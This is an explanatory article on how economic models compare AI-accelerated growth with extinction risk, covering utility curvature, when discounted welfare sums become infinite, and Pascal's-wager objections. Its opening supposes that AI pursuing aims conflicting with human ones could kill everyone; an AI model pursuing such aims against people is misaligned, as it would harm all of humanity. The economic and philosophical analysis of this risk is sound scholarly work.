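# Infinite welfare sums in economic models of AI growth and extinction risk

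## How economists weigh AI growth against extinction risk

Economists who study artificial intelligence (AI) ask how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting in return for much faster growth in living standards. Machines able to do all human work, including research, could make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has, but they could also kill everyone if they pursued aims that conflict with human ones. Several papers since 2023 add up people's well-being over all future time, once with the AI and once without it. They then multiply the total with AI by the chance that humanity survives the AI's arrival, and compare the result with the total without it.

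Economists who compare total future well-being with and without AI may find that one of the totals is infinite. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), whose title uses the informal name for the probability that AI ends in human extinction, works through a grid of cases. In one, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and well-being counts for about 3% less for each year it lies in the future. If extra consumption loses its value fairly quickly as people get richer, the model's decision-maker rejects AI once the risk of immediate extinction exceeds about 0.28%. If it loses its value more slowly, the decision-maker accepts any risk short of certainty. The growth forecast and the kind of catastrophe are the same under both assumptions, but under the second the total for the AI future is infinite, and even a tiny chance of an infinite total outweighs any finite one.

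### Consumption, utility and the welfare sum

These models start with consumption, the goods and services that a person uses in a year, corrected for inflation. Consumption is usually written as c, and the simplest assumption is that it grows at a constant rate g, so that consumption t years from now is c0·e^(gt). Over a decade, it rises by a little over a fifth if g is 2% a year and twentyfold if g is 30%.

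Flow utility, written u(c), is the well-being a person gets from consumption c at one moment. An extra thousand dollars adds less to a rich person's well-being than to a poor person's, so u(c) rises more and more slowly as c increases.

Time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which a model discounts utility because it comes later. With ρ at 3%, utility t years away is weighted by e^(−0.03t), which is one half after 23 years and about 5% after a century. The rate can reflect impatience or, as Growiec and Prettner point out, people's fear that they or humanity will not survive to enjoy later years.

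Adding up flow utility over all future time, with these weights, gives the welfare sum:

W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c(t)) dt

The integral sign means continuous addition, here from today onwards without end. The formula follows one representative person. Steady population growth only lowers ρ by the population growth rate, so a ρ of 3% may already include this reduction.

When the outcome is uncertain, economists calculate expected welfare by multiplying the welfare sum of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An even chance of 300 or 100 gives an expected welfare of 200. Economists assume that expected welfare is maximised by a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's interests and has no rivals.

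### Curvature, and what it is worth to be alive

To get numbers out of this, a modeler has to pick a formula for u(c). Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used the most common one in macroeconomics, which has constant relative risk aversion (CRRA). A person with such a utility function is equally wary of gambling a given percentage of consumption whether rich or poor:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ) if γ is not 1

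u(c) = ū + log c if γ = 1

The parameter γ (θ in some papers) is the curvature of utility, which determines how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption grows. When consumption doubles, one more unit is worth 62% as much as before if γ is 0.7, half as much if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. If γ is above 1, the term after ū is negative and shrinks towards zero as people get richer, so flow utility never rises above ū. Economists call this bounded utility. If γ is 1 or below, flow utility has no upper limit.

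Economists leave the constant ū out of most growth problems because it adds the same amount to both sides of a comparison. It matters for extinction because humanity would then lose ū along with everything else. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. This choice is harmless in itself, since utility has no natural zero, but it means that a life worth living must have positive utility. Without the constant, CRRA utility is negative at every level of consumption whenever γ exceeds 1 (at γ = 2 and c = 1, it equals −1), so the model would rank death above life for everyone.

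How far ū must lift the curve depends on how much people value staying alive. Jones measures this by the value of a year of life, in multiples of a year's consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)·c)

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by it turns utility into money, and dividing by c turns money into years of consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a value of a statistical life of around $10 million. Economists infer such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Spread over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, this comes to $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. Somebody with v = 6 would give up about 6% of a year's consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing that year.

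This number determines ū. With today's consumption as the unit, so that c0 = 1, the formula for v reduces to ū + 1/(1−γ), or to ū when γ = 1. Setting v = 6 then gives ū = 7 for γ = 2, ū = 6 for γ = 1 and ū ≈ 2.67 for γ = 0.7.

The risk a planner accepts can depend heavily on how the model sets the level of utility. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum and measure consumption in multiples of it, without using what people would pay to stay alive. Their published results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which looks more like an income in dollars than a multiple of subsistence. At a curvature of 1.5, that makes one year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, so their planner accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, apparently a slip for the probability of 0.0028 in their table.) If their growth rates, discounting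 and curvature stayed the same and only ū changed, so that a year of life was worth six years of consumption, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 16%.

### The risk cutoff

Jones gives the planner a single decision. Adopting the AI brings faster growth and, at once, a probability δ that everyone dies. Write W0 for the welfare sum without the AI and WA for the sum with it if humanity survives. Extinction is worth zero, so expected welfare with the AI is (1−δ)·WA + δ·0, and the planner adopts if

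(1−δ)·WA > W0

Both sums are positive. Dividing by WA and rearranging gives the risk cutoff, the highest one-off probability of extinction at which adoption is still worthwhile:

δ* = 1 − W0/WA

The largest extinction risk worth accepting, δ*, depends only on the ratio of the welfare sum without AI to the sum with it, WA. An AI that doubled the welfare sum would justify a risk of up to one half, and one that raised it by a tenth would justify about 9%. As WA grows without limit, the ratio approaches zero and δ* approaches 1.

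Jones acknowledges that the set-up leaves out a good deal. The planner cannot wait until the AI is safer or spend money to make it safer. A 10% chance that everybody dies also counts as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, because each person faces the same odds either way. Many people feel that the first is worse, and a planner who agreed would accept less risk.

A single numerical example, the reference gamble, makes different treatments of the problem easier to compare. It takes its 3% time preference and 30% growth with AI from the Growiec and Prettner case described above. Growth without AI is 2%, and a year of life is worth six years of consumption, as in Jones. The risk is immediate and occurs once, and extinction has a value of zero. Curvature is set to 0.7, 1 or 2.

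The sums are easiest to follow with log utility, where γ is 1. Flow utility at time t is then 6 + gt, and its discounted sum is 6/ρ + g/ρ². This sum is 200 + 22.2 = 222.2 without the AI and 200 + 333.3 = 533.3 with it, so the cutoff is 1 − 222.2/533.3, or about 58%. The same steps give the table's entries for the other two values of γ. The unit of welfare in the table is one year of today's consumption.

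| Curvature γ | Constant ū | W0 (no AI) | WA (AI, humanity survives) | Risk cutoff δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.67 | 227.8 | infinite | any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 6 | 222.2 | 533.3 | 58.3% |
| 2 | 7 | 213.3 | 230.3 | 7.4% |

The values in the column for the world without AI are nearly the same for all three planners. They disagree almost entirely because they value consumption growth of 30% a year differently. Ten years of this growth raises flow utility from 6 to about 10.9 when γ is 0.7, to 9 with log utility, and to only 6.95 when γ is 2, where utility cannot exceed 7. At a one-in-five chance of extinction, the planner with γ = 2 refuses AI and the other two accept it. At three in five, the log planner also refuses. The planner with γ = 0.7 never refuses, because the welfare sum is infinite. It would be finite only if ρ exceeded (1−γ)g, but here ρ is 3% and (1−γ)g is 9%.

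### How fast AI could make the economy grow

The historical record supports the assumption of 2% annual growth without AI fairly well. Jones gives 2% as the American average over the past 150 years, and Growiec and Prettner use 1.75%. For growth with AI, Jones assumed 10%, which he acknowledged was generous to the technology. Growiec and Prettner expect 20% to 30% if AI takes over all work, and ran simulations with rates from 5% to 40%.

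The argument for such rates is that AI could remove the labor bottleneck. Output is held back today by a scarcity of workers, whose numbers can't be increased the way machines can. In their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), Trammell and Korinek show that if machines become good enough substitutes for people, output rises with the stock of machines, and growth depends on how quickly machines can produce more machines. Scarce land and raw materials would slow this growth, though perhaps not by much. If natural resources earn 5% of income, full automation still raises the long-run growth rate more than tenfold in their model. Growiec and Prettner base their rates of 20% to 30% on how quickly computing power has accumulated in the past.

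The most extreme case is a singularity, in which consumption reaches infinity at a finite date. Trammell and Korinek note in the 2020 version of their survey that basic physics rules out both a singularity and exponential growth that lasts forever. Economists still use both as benchmarks for growth that might resemble them for a while.

Forecasters disagree sharply about whether AI will greatly speed up economic growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) converts published forecasts into yearly rates. These range from 30% growth by the end of the decade, as the AI commentator Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested, to a boost of about 0.12% a year for ten years, the midpoint of estimates by the economist Daron Acemoglu. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) falls between the two, with a scenario modeled on past industrial revolutions in which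 AI multiplies GDP growth by about 2.3. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, uses one model to compare several scenarios. In the modest scenario AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, and in the extreme one growth reaches 15% a year. The paper assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out catastrophic risk.

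Different readings of the same technology explain only part of the gap between growth forecasts. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, traces the gap to assumptions about how many tasks AI can do, how fast firms adopt it and how much the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. These human bottlenecks have had the most attention lately. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that production is a chain of tasks with weak links, and that growth will not take off until AI has automated the vast majority of them. A model cited in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) produces a singularity despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks fast enough. Current data cannot settle the matter. Trammell and Korinek find no acceleration in growth so far, but they add that a takeoff driven by automated research would give little advance warning in economic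 statistics.

Jones thinks that weak links delay the gains from AI and may bring the dangers forward, which changes the gamble. If the extinction risk in the reference gamble is still immediate but 30% growth begins only after twenty years, the cutoff with log utility falls from 58% to about 43%.

Most of these forecasts cover between a few years and a decade. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030, largely because their model does not include rapid advances in robotics. A welfare sum also requires a growth rate for every later year, and whether the sum is finite depends entirely on the distant years that no forecast covers.

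## When the discounted sum is finite and when it is not

The welfare sum is finite if discounting shrinks the weight of later years faster than growth raises the utility enjoyed in them. For steady growth, this takes only a few lines of algebra. Set today's consumption to 1, so that consumption after t years is e^(gt). If γ is not 1, flow utility at that date is

u = ū + e^((1−γ)gt)/(1−γ)

The first term never changes. The second grows at the rate (1−γ)g, because raising consumption to the power 1−γ multiplies its growth rate by 1−γ. With γ at 0.7, consumption growth of 30% a year makes this term grow by 9% a year. Weighting both terms by e^(−ρt) and adding over all future time gives

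W = ū ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) dt + (1/(1−γ)) ∫₀^∞ e^(−(ρ−(1−γ)g)t) dt

The integral of e^(−xt) from zero to infinity equals 1/x if x is positive, and is infinite if x is zero or negative. In the second integral x is ρ − (1−γ)g, so the sum is finite only if

ρ > (1−γ)g

and its value is then ū/ρ + 1/((1−γ)(ρ−(1−γ)g)). For the reference gamble without AI, at γ = 0.7, the two terms are 88.9 and 138.9, which add up to the 227.8 in the earlier table.

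| Consumption growth g | ρ must exceed (γ = 0.7) | Yearly change in the discounted second term at ρ = 3% | Welfare sum at ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6% | −2.4% | 227.8 |
| 10% | 3% | none | infinite |
| 30% | 9% | +6% | infinite |

At 10% growth, discounting and growth cancel exactly. Every future year adds the same amount to the total, about 3.3 years' worth of today's consumption, so the total grows without limit. At 30% growth, each year adds more than the one before, and the total reaches about 1,100 years' worth of today's consumption after 50 years, 22,000 after a century and 9 million after two centuries.

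The sum grows without bound as ρ falls toward the threshold, rather than jumping to infinity there. If growth stays at 30%, the sum rises from 133 at ρ = 12% to 360 at 10% and about 3,400 at 9.1%. A planner whose ρ is slightly above the threshold therefore has a finite sum, but nearly all of it comes from the distant future.

Growiec and Prettner report results for 20 combinations of time preference and AI-driven growth at a curvature of 0.7. Only three give a number for the tolerable risk of immediate extinction. In 12 others, the sum is infinite with AI and finite without it. In the remaining five, where ρ is 0.2%, both sums are infinite. Even the 1.75% growth without AI is too fast in these cases, because 0.3 × 1.75% is about 0.5%, which exceeds ρ. These five cases violate the paper's stated assumption that welfare without AI is finite.

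### Log utility, bounded utility and population

With log utility, exponential growth in consumption raises flow utility by the same amount, g, every year. Discounting shrinks the weight of each year by a constant percentage, which eventually outpaces any linear rise in utility. The growth term from the reference gamble, g/ρ², is therefore finite for any constant g as long as ρ is positive. It can still be very large, because halving ρ quadruples it. With 30% growth, the term is 333 at a ρ of 3%, 3,000 at 1%, and 75,000 at the 0.2% in Growiec and Prettner's grid. Even at a ρ of 3%, a fifth of the growth term comes from years more than a century away.

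When γ exceeds 1, flow utility cannot rise above ū, so the discounted sum cannot exceed ū/ρ and is finite for any positive ρ. The condition ρ > (1−γ)g is weaker, because its right-hand side is negative. With γ at 2 and growth at 2%, a ρ of −1% would satisfy it. But ū itself requires a positive ρ, because a constant benefit summed forever without discounting is infinite. Growth models that leave out ū can therefore use slightly negative discount rates, but models of extinction need ū and so require a positive ρ.

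If the planner counts people, population growth at rate n makes these conditions harder to meet, because it lowers ρ to ρ − n. If ρ is 3% and n is 1%, the growth term for log utility at 30% growth rises from 333 to 750. If n exceeds ρ, the sum is infinite at any curvature, even with no growth in consumption per person, because the number of lives worth living grows faster than discounting shrinks their weight. A planner who cares only about average utility ignores n. Growiec and Prettner also consider a compromise in which population gets partial weight, so the planner subtracts only a fraction of n. Only population growth in the far future affects whether the sum is finite, so the original conditions still apply if population levels off.

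### The same condition as an interest rate

Economists often write the condition as a comparison between the interest rate r and the growth rate. Suppose that somebody gives up one unit of consumption and invests it for a year. They get back 1 + r units, but two things make each unit worth less to them. Time preference takes off about ρ. They will also be richer by g, and with CRRA utility this lowers the value of an extra unit by about γg. They are content with their plan if the interest rate exactly makes up for both:

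r = ρ + γg

This equation is called the Ramsey rule, after the economist Frank Ramsey. Subtracting g from both sides gives r − g = ρ − (1−γ)g, so the interest rate exceeds the growth rate exactly when ρ exceeds (1−γ)g. In the reference gamble at γ = 0.7, r is 4.4% without AI, above the growth rate of 2%, and 24% with AI, below the growth rate of 30%. With log utility, the interest rate with AI would be 33%.

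If the interest rate r exceeds the growth rate of consumption g, the future stream of consumption has a finite price today, equal to 1/(r−g) years of current consumption, or about 42 years in the case without AI. If r is below g, consumption grows faster than interest discounts it, and no finite sum of money could buy the stream. Here r is the rate at which the planner would be content with the assumed growth path, and it need not match any actual market rate.

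An equation in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a 1960s conference volume, splits the interest rate into the same two components and adds a third for population growth. As the population grows, more people share the proceeds of any investment. If the planner considers only average utility, r becomes ρ + n + γg. Total consumption grows at g + n, so requiring r to exceed this growth rate again gives ρ > (1−γ)g.

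Students of growth theory usually meet the condition in a third form, the transversality condition. Kamihigashi (2004), in *Necessity of the Transversality Condition for Stochastic Models with Bounded or CRRA*, describes it as the requirement that the value of optimal stocks at infinity be zero, so an optimal plan does not pile up wealth that nobody will ever use. On a steady path capital grows at g while interest discounts its value at r, so today's value of the capital left in year t is proportional to e^((g−r)t). This value shrinks to zero over time if r exceeds g and grows without limit if r is below g.

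Kamihigashi proves that every optimal plan meets the transversality condition if utility is bounded or logarithmic. For other CRRA functions, the proof requires lifetime utility to be finite under the optimal plan. Kamihigashi also gives an example in which the condition fails even though the planner discounts the future, whereas economists often attribute such failures to a lack of discounting. In the example, technology improves just fast enough to cancel the discounting, as in the 10% row of the table above. Lifetime utility is infinite, and the discounted value of capital does not approach zero.

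### When growth keeps accelerating

If machines improve machines, the economy's growth rate may increase over time instead of staying constant. Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of growth explosion, using labels from earlier work by Aghion and colleagues. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but consumption is finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, which is the singularity described earlier.

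For γ below 1, a Type I explosion makes the sum infinite at any discount rate. Flow utility eventually grows at close to (1−γ) times the growth rate of consumption. Because consumption growth rises without limit in a Type I explosion, the growth rate of flow utility eventually exceeds ρ and stays above it, though this happens later when ρ is higher.

Log utility gives a finite sum in some Type I explosions. If the growth rate rises in a straight line, log consumption rises with the square of time, and discounting still overwhelms it. The threshold comes when the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Suppose that it starts at g and rises at a rate a, so that log consumption rises like e^(at). The growth term in the sum is then

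g/(ρ(ρ−a))

which is finite only if a is below ρ. With ρ at 3%, log utility therefore diverges if the growth rate doubles every 23 years or faster. Such a path does not look explosive at first. Starting from 2%, growth would reach 4% after 23 years and 30% only after 90, yet the welfare sum would be infinite if the doubling never stopped.

Type II explosions look more extreme, but with log utility the years before the singularity contribute surprisingly little. Let S be the date of the singularity and let consumption follow

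c(t) = (1 − t/S)^(−k)

where a larger k means faster growth at any given distance from S. The growth rate at time t is k/(S−t). If k is 1 and the singularity is 50 years away, growth is 2% today, 4% after 25 years and 20% after 45. Without discounting, the log of consumption adds up to kS over the whole period, or 50 in this example. Discounting at 3% reduces it to about 17. Including the constant ū of 6, the welfare sum up to the moment of the singularity is about 173, less than the 222 that 2% growth for ever would provide.

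With log utility, the years before the singularity add only a finite amount, because consumption is extremely high only briefly. It exceeds a million times today's level only in the last 26 minutes, and the log of a million is about 14. The sum is infinite because consumption, and therefore its log, is infinite after the singularity. If γ exceeds 1, even the years after the singularity add only a finite amount, since flow utility stays at its upper bound.

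With γ below 1, the sum can diverge before the singularity arrives. The part of flow utility that depends on consumption now rises like (1−t/S)^(−k(1−γ)), and its integral up to S is finite only if

k(1−γ) < 1

At γ = 0.7, the sum is finite only if k is below about 3.3. Discounting does not change this threshold, because over a fixed number of years it only scales utility down by a limited factor.

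The exponent k depends on how strongly growth feeds on itself. If the growth rate is proportional to consumption raised to some power φ, then k is 1/φ, and the condition for a finite sum becomes φ > 1−γ. When φ is 1, each doubling of consumption doubles the growth rate, k is 1, and the sum is finite. When φ is 0.25, each doubling raises the growth rate by 19%, and k is 4. An economy growing at 2% today would then be 200 years from its singularity instead of 50, but for γ = 0.7 the sum would diverge as the singularity approached, because weaker feedback gives people much longer at enormous levels of consumption beforehand.

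### When the planner chooses how much to save

A planner can influence the growth rate, since an economy that saves more can grow faster. In the simplest model, capital earns the same net return R however much of it there is. Any net income that people do not consume adds to the capital stock, so an economy that saves a share s of its net income grows at sR. Growiec and Prettner arrive at this kind of economy for a world of full automation, where output is roughly proportional to the stock of machines.

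The interest rate is now R, and the Ramsey rule gives the growth rate that the planner wants:

g = (R − ρ)/γ

With a return of 30% and ρ at 3%, a planner with γ = 2 wants growth of 13.5% and saves 45% of income. A log planner wants 27% and saves 90%. A planner with γ = 0.7 wants 38.6%, which is impossible, because the economy grows by only 30% even if people consume nothing at all. The desired growth rate is feasible, with something left over to consume, only if it is below R. Rearranged, this requires

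ρ > (1−γ)R

If ρ is below this threshold, the planner can always gain by postponing consumption. If the planner delays any plan with a finite welfare sum by ten years and reinvests everything in the meantime, a 30% return increases the capital stock twentyfold, so the same plan can then be carried out at 20 times the scale. With γ at 0.7, this makes the part of utility that depends on consumption about 2.5 times as large. Ten years of discounting at 3% reduces it by only a quarter, so that part of the sum is 82% higher than without the delay. Another ten years of waiting raises it by a further 82%. But a planner who waits forever consumes nothing, which is the worst possible plan.

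Some plans in this economy have infinite sums, but none of them is the best plan either. Any constant saving rate above one third makes the sum infinite, since growth then exceeds 10%. The planner therefore cannot choose between saving 40% and saving 90% by comparing sums, although people would live very differently under the two plans.

Freni, Gozzi and Salvadori (2004), in *Existence of Optimal Strategies in linear Multisector Models*, prove the result for an economy with many goods, of which people consume only one. Here R is the highest steady rate at which the economy can reproduce the consumption good. They count a plan as optimal only if its sum is finite and no feasible plan does better. An optimal plan exists if R is greater than (R−ρ)/γ, and none exists if R is smaller. When the two are equal, whether one exists depends on the technology. In one of their examples, an optimal plan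 exists if γ is below 0.5 but not if it is between 0.5 and 1.

The threshold in each condition depends on γ, which is hard to measure. *Infinite Horizon Investment—Consumption Policies*, a paper in *Management Science*, gives a condition without γ. It shows that a best policy exists for any utility function with diminishing returns, bounded or not, if the discount rate exceeds the average growth rate of assets and a mild technical condition holds. Such utility cannot keep growing faster than consumption, so its exact shape does not matter. But if assets could grow at 30% a year, ρ would also have to exceed 30%, and well-being ten years from now would count for less than 5% of well-being today.

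Earlier economists, whose models did not include automation, found a much lower threshold. Koopmans, in *On the Concept of Optimal Economic Growth*, thought the subject too unfamiliar to choose a welfare criterion before seeing what it implied, so he tried positive, zero and negative discount rates in a simple model of production. He found that zero was the lowest rate for which an optimal path exists. With a given technology and a limited number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the last, so consumption per person cannot grow forever and only a negative rate makes endless delay attractive. Weighting welfare by population subtracts population growth from ρ, which can make the rate negative. Mirrlees (1967), in *Optimum Growth when Technology is Changing*, and Brock and Gale (1969), in *Optimal growth under factor augmenting progress*, studied economies with technical progress,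 where consumption per person can keep rising.

Full automation removes the shortage of workers that held down the return on capital in Koopmans's model. The threshold for ρ then rises from zero to (1−γ)R, or 9% in the example with a 30% return. In the best outcome that Growiec and Prettner consider, a perfectly aligned AI runs the economy and maximises humanity's welfare sum. If γ is 0.7 and ρ is 3%, the AI's task has no solution because ρ is below the threshold. Growiec and Prettner avoid this problem in their calculations by fixing the growth rate in advance.

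A best plan may still exist if people want things that machines cannot multiply quickly. Freni, Gozzi and Salvadori (2010), in *Existence of optimal strategies in linear multisector models with several consumption goods*, replace R with an average of the rates at which the economy can reproduce each good, and the type of average depends on people's tastes. If the goods are perfect substitutes, only the fastest rate matters, and if people need them in fixed proportions, only the slowest does. In the intermediate case where people spend a constant share of their budget on each good, the average weights each rate by that share.

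Suppose the economy can expand some goods by 30% a year and others, such as personal care by humans, by only 2%. With γ at 0.7 and ρ at 3%, the average growth rate has to stay below 10% for a best plan to exist. If the goods are perfect substitutes, no best plan exists. If people spend constant shares of their budget on them, one exists as long as the fast-growing goods take up less than about 29% of spending. If people need the goods in fixed proportions, the average is 2%, and a best plan exists however fast the rest of the economy could grow.

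## What an infinite sum does to the decision

If the welfare sum with AI is infinite, a planner who maximises expected welfare accepts any extinction risk short of certainty. The argument has four premises:

1. The planner chooses the option with the highest expected welfare.
2. Extinction has a value of zero.
3. If humanity survives, the welfare sum with AI is infinite.
4. The welfare sum without AI is finite.

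Expected welfare with AI is then (1−δ)·∞ + δ·0. Any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite, so the planner chooses AI whenever δ is below 1. In the reference gamble at γ = 0.7, the planner would accept even a one-in-a-million chance of survival, because a millionth of infinity exceeds 227.8, the welfare without AI. By comparison, the cutoff for δ was 58% for the log planner and 7.4% for the planner with γ = 2.

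The infinite sum changes the decision only when the risk is very large. Growiec and Prettner list nine estimates of the probability of AI doom, from researchers, executives and forecasters. Seven are above 7.4%, so the planner with γ = 2 would refuse AI under any of them. The log planner and the planner with γ = 0.7 would disagree only about the three estimates above 58%, those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Dan Hendrycks and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all work on AI risk.

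Giving extinction a different finite value would not change the planner's decision. Even if extinction counted as minus a billion instead of zero, expected welfare with AI would still be infinite. A planner who treated any probability below one in a million as zero would refuse AI if the chance of survival were lower than that, but would still accept a 99.99% risk of extinction.

Jones gets the same result from a singularity. If AI immediately makes consumption infinite and γ is 1 or less, his cutoff is 100%. He calls this "unappealing" and notes that much of economics focuses on γ above 1, where the cutoff stays well below 100%.

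### Immediate and delayed extinction

Growiec and Prettner consider two kinds of catastrophe. In one, AI may kill everyone immediately, and they calculate the highest probability of this the planner would accept. In the other, AI is certain to kill everyone, but only after a period of fast growth, and they calculate how long that period must be for the planner to accept it. The table shows some of their results for γ = 0.7, with growth of 1.75% in the world without AI.

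| Growth with AI | Time preference ρ | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Years of growth needed before certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 22% | 43 |
| 5% | 3% | 40% | 62 |
| 5% | 1% | any risk short of certainty | 144 |
| 5% | 0.2% | not defined | no number is enough |
| 30% | 5% | any risk short of certainty | 16 |
| 30% | 3% | any risk short of certainty | 20 |
| 30% | 1% | any risk short of certainty | 36 |
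| 30% | 0.2% | not defined | no number is enough |

In the full grid for immediate extinction, the 12 cells where only the AI sum is infinite are labeled "TAI", for transformative AI, meaning the planner builds it at any risk short of certainty. The five cells where both sums are infinite are labeled "not defined". The grid's three numbers are the 22% and 40% shown above, and 56% for 10% growth with ρ at 5%.

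The last column contains ordinary numbers even where the risk column does not, because a sum over a limited number of years is always finite. With ρ at 3%, the planner would give up endless growth of 1.75% for 20 years of 30% growth, after which everybody dies. By then consumption would be about 440 times today's level. Under the reference gamble's assumptions, which value a year of life at six years of consumption, the planner would require 24 years. Much of this planner's willingness to trade survival for growth therefore comes from low curvature combined with discounting, and would remain without the infinite sum.

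When ρ is only 0.2%, the welfare sum without AI is infinite, so no finite number of prosperous years with AI can compensate for certain extinction. Growiec and Prettner enter "no TAI" in all five cells for this discount rate, and do the same in their tables for an extinction hazard that rises with consumption. If the catastrophe is an immediate gamble instead, a planner with the same discount rate cannot decide.

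An infinite sum also makes the planner decide differently when extinction is nearly certain than when it is certain. Growiec and Prettner include a case with a tiny risk of immediate extinction and a further risk of extinction after 50 years. If growth with AI is 5%, ρ is 1% and extinction after 50 years is certain, the planner refuses AI, because extinction would have to be at least 144 years away, according to the table. If there is any chance of escaping extinction, the planner accepts AI even at a 99.9999% risk, because that chance leads to an infinite sum.

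### Risk cutoffs close to the threshold

As the welfare sum with AI approaches infinity, the cutoff rises smoothly towards 100%. In Growiec and Prettner's set-up with γ at 0.7 and 5% growth, the sum is infinite if ρ is 1.5% or less. The cutoff is 40% when ρ is 3%, 67% at 2%, 91% at 1.6% and 99% at 1.51%. The planner requires a chance of survival equal to W0/WA. Near the threshold, WA is roughly proportional to 1/(ρ − 1.5%), so halving the gap between ρ and 1.5% nearly halves the required chance of survival.

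Lowering the curvature, γ, has the same effect. In the reference gamble, where ρ is 3% and growth with AI is 30%, the sum becomes infinite when γ falls to 0.9. The cutoff rises from 58% when γ is 1 to 74% at 0.95, 94% at 0.91 and 99% at 0.901.

Rejecting infinite numbers as meaningless does not solve the problem, because a planner with γ at 0.901 has a finite sum and still accepts a 99% chance that everybody dies. If the sum is infinite, the planner also loses any way to compare one risk with another.

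### Infinite sums and the value of safety

Suppose engineers could reduce the extinction risk from AI from 99% to 1%. To a planner who counts welfare after survival as infinite, the two versions of AI are equally good, since a 1% chance and a 99% chance of infinite welfare both have infinite expected value. The planner therefore has no reason to pay for the safer version.

The planner also has no reason to refuse to spend on safety. If γ is 0.7, giving up nine tenths of consumption in every future year only halves the part of utility that depends on consumption, and half of an infinite sum is infinite. Waiting a century for safer AI doesn't lower the total either, because the sum that begins a hundred years from now is still infinite. Spending nothing on safety, spending almost everything and postponing the decision therefore all tie, each with an infinite total.

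If the sum is finite, reducing extinction risk has a finite value that can be measured in consumption. In the reference gamble with log utility, surviving with AI is worth 533 years of today's consumption, so removing one percentage point of risk is worth about 5.3 years. Growiec and Prettner express this value as the share of consumption that the planner would give up in every future year. With log utility, 30% growth and ρ at 3%, their planner would give up 87.5% to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Cutting consumption to an eighth lowers log utility by about 2.1 in each year, and the discounted total of these losses is 69, a tenth of the 692 that survival with AI is worth in their set-up.

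If nobody could reduce the risk, the same planner would accept AI at any risk up to 45%. The two results are consistent because a future valuable enough to justify a large gamble also justifies a large sacrifice to protect it.

Growiec and Prettner calculate willingness to pay only for log utility (γ = 1), so the infinite cases never arise. They explain that planners with γ above 1 would either refuse AI or give up almost all their consumption to avoid the risk, and that most empirical estimates of γ are above 1. Log utility therefore gives the lowest willingness to pay among the values of γ they consider realistic. But they also claim that the planner is willing to pay a remarkable amount even if flow utility is unbounded. Their calculations support this for log utility, which is unbounded but has a finite discounted sum under steady growth. At γ = 0.7, the AI sum is infinite in 17 of their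 20 cases, and willingness to pay can't be calculated from expected welfare in any of those 17.

In the other three cases at γ = 0.7, the same method puts the price of removing a 10% risk at about 29% of consumption, far below the log planner's. The price barely changes as the sum grows, because the utility lost by giving up a constant share of consumption grows too. The price therefore depends on the ratio between the two sums. Close to the threshold, the planner would pay just under 30% to remove the risk, but would accept a risk of up to 99% if there were no way to reduce it. At the threshold, the comparison no longer gives a price because both sides are infinite.

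### Pascal's wager

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning to argue for belief in God. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and every other outcome is finite. The expected value of believing is therefore infinite as long as the probability that God exists is above zero. In the AI version, surviving with AI replaces salvation, and the probability of survival replaces that probability.

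*Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek 2003) argues that Pascal's conclusion does not follow even if all his premises are true. Suppose you toss a coin and resolve to believe in God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinite, so this plan has the same expected value as believing outright. So does a plan to believe only if your lottery ticket wins. Philosophers call such plans mixed strategies because they leave the choice of action to chance. Since they all tie with belief, Pascal has given no reason to prefer belief to any of them.

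Hájek then extends the objection to every action. Even a committed atheist has some chance of ending up a believer, and a tiny chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so every action is as good as every other. Hájek concludes that such infinite utilities have no place in decision theory.

The extension undermines the fourth premise of the argument for AI. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the world without AI grows at 1.75% a year forever. A real decision against AI could not guarantee this, because somebody might still build it a century later and humanity might survive. If the chance of that is even one in a billion, the expected sum from refusing AI is also infinite. The 12 cells in which the planner accepts any risk then become undefined, like the other five. An infinite sum therefore supports building AI no more than it supports banning it.

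*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* answers the coin-toss objection by noting that people can choose more than once. Someone who loses the toss is still an unbeliever and faces the wager again. A planner who tossed a coin each year to decide whether to build AI would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of still not having it after ten years. But this gives the planner no reason to keep tossing, since never tossing the coin also has infinite expected value if somebody else might build AI later.

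Another response is to add a tie-breaking rule. Hájek discusses the philosopher George Schlesinger's proposal that, among options with infinite expected value, people should choose the one most likely to yield the infinite payoff. The planner would then prefer a 1% extinction risk to a 99% risk, but would also accept any sacrifice that leaves the sum infinite in order to reduce the risk. For example, the planner would give up nine tenths of all future consumption to reduce the risk from 1% to 0.999%, or wait a thousand years for the same reduction if waiting carried no dangers of its own.

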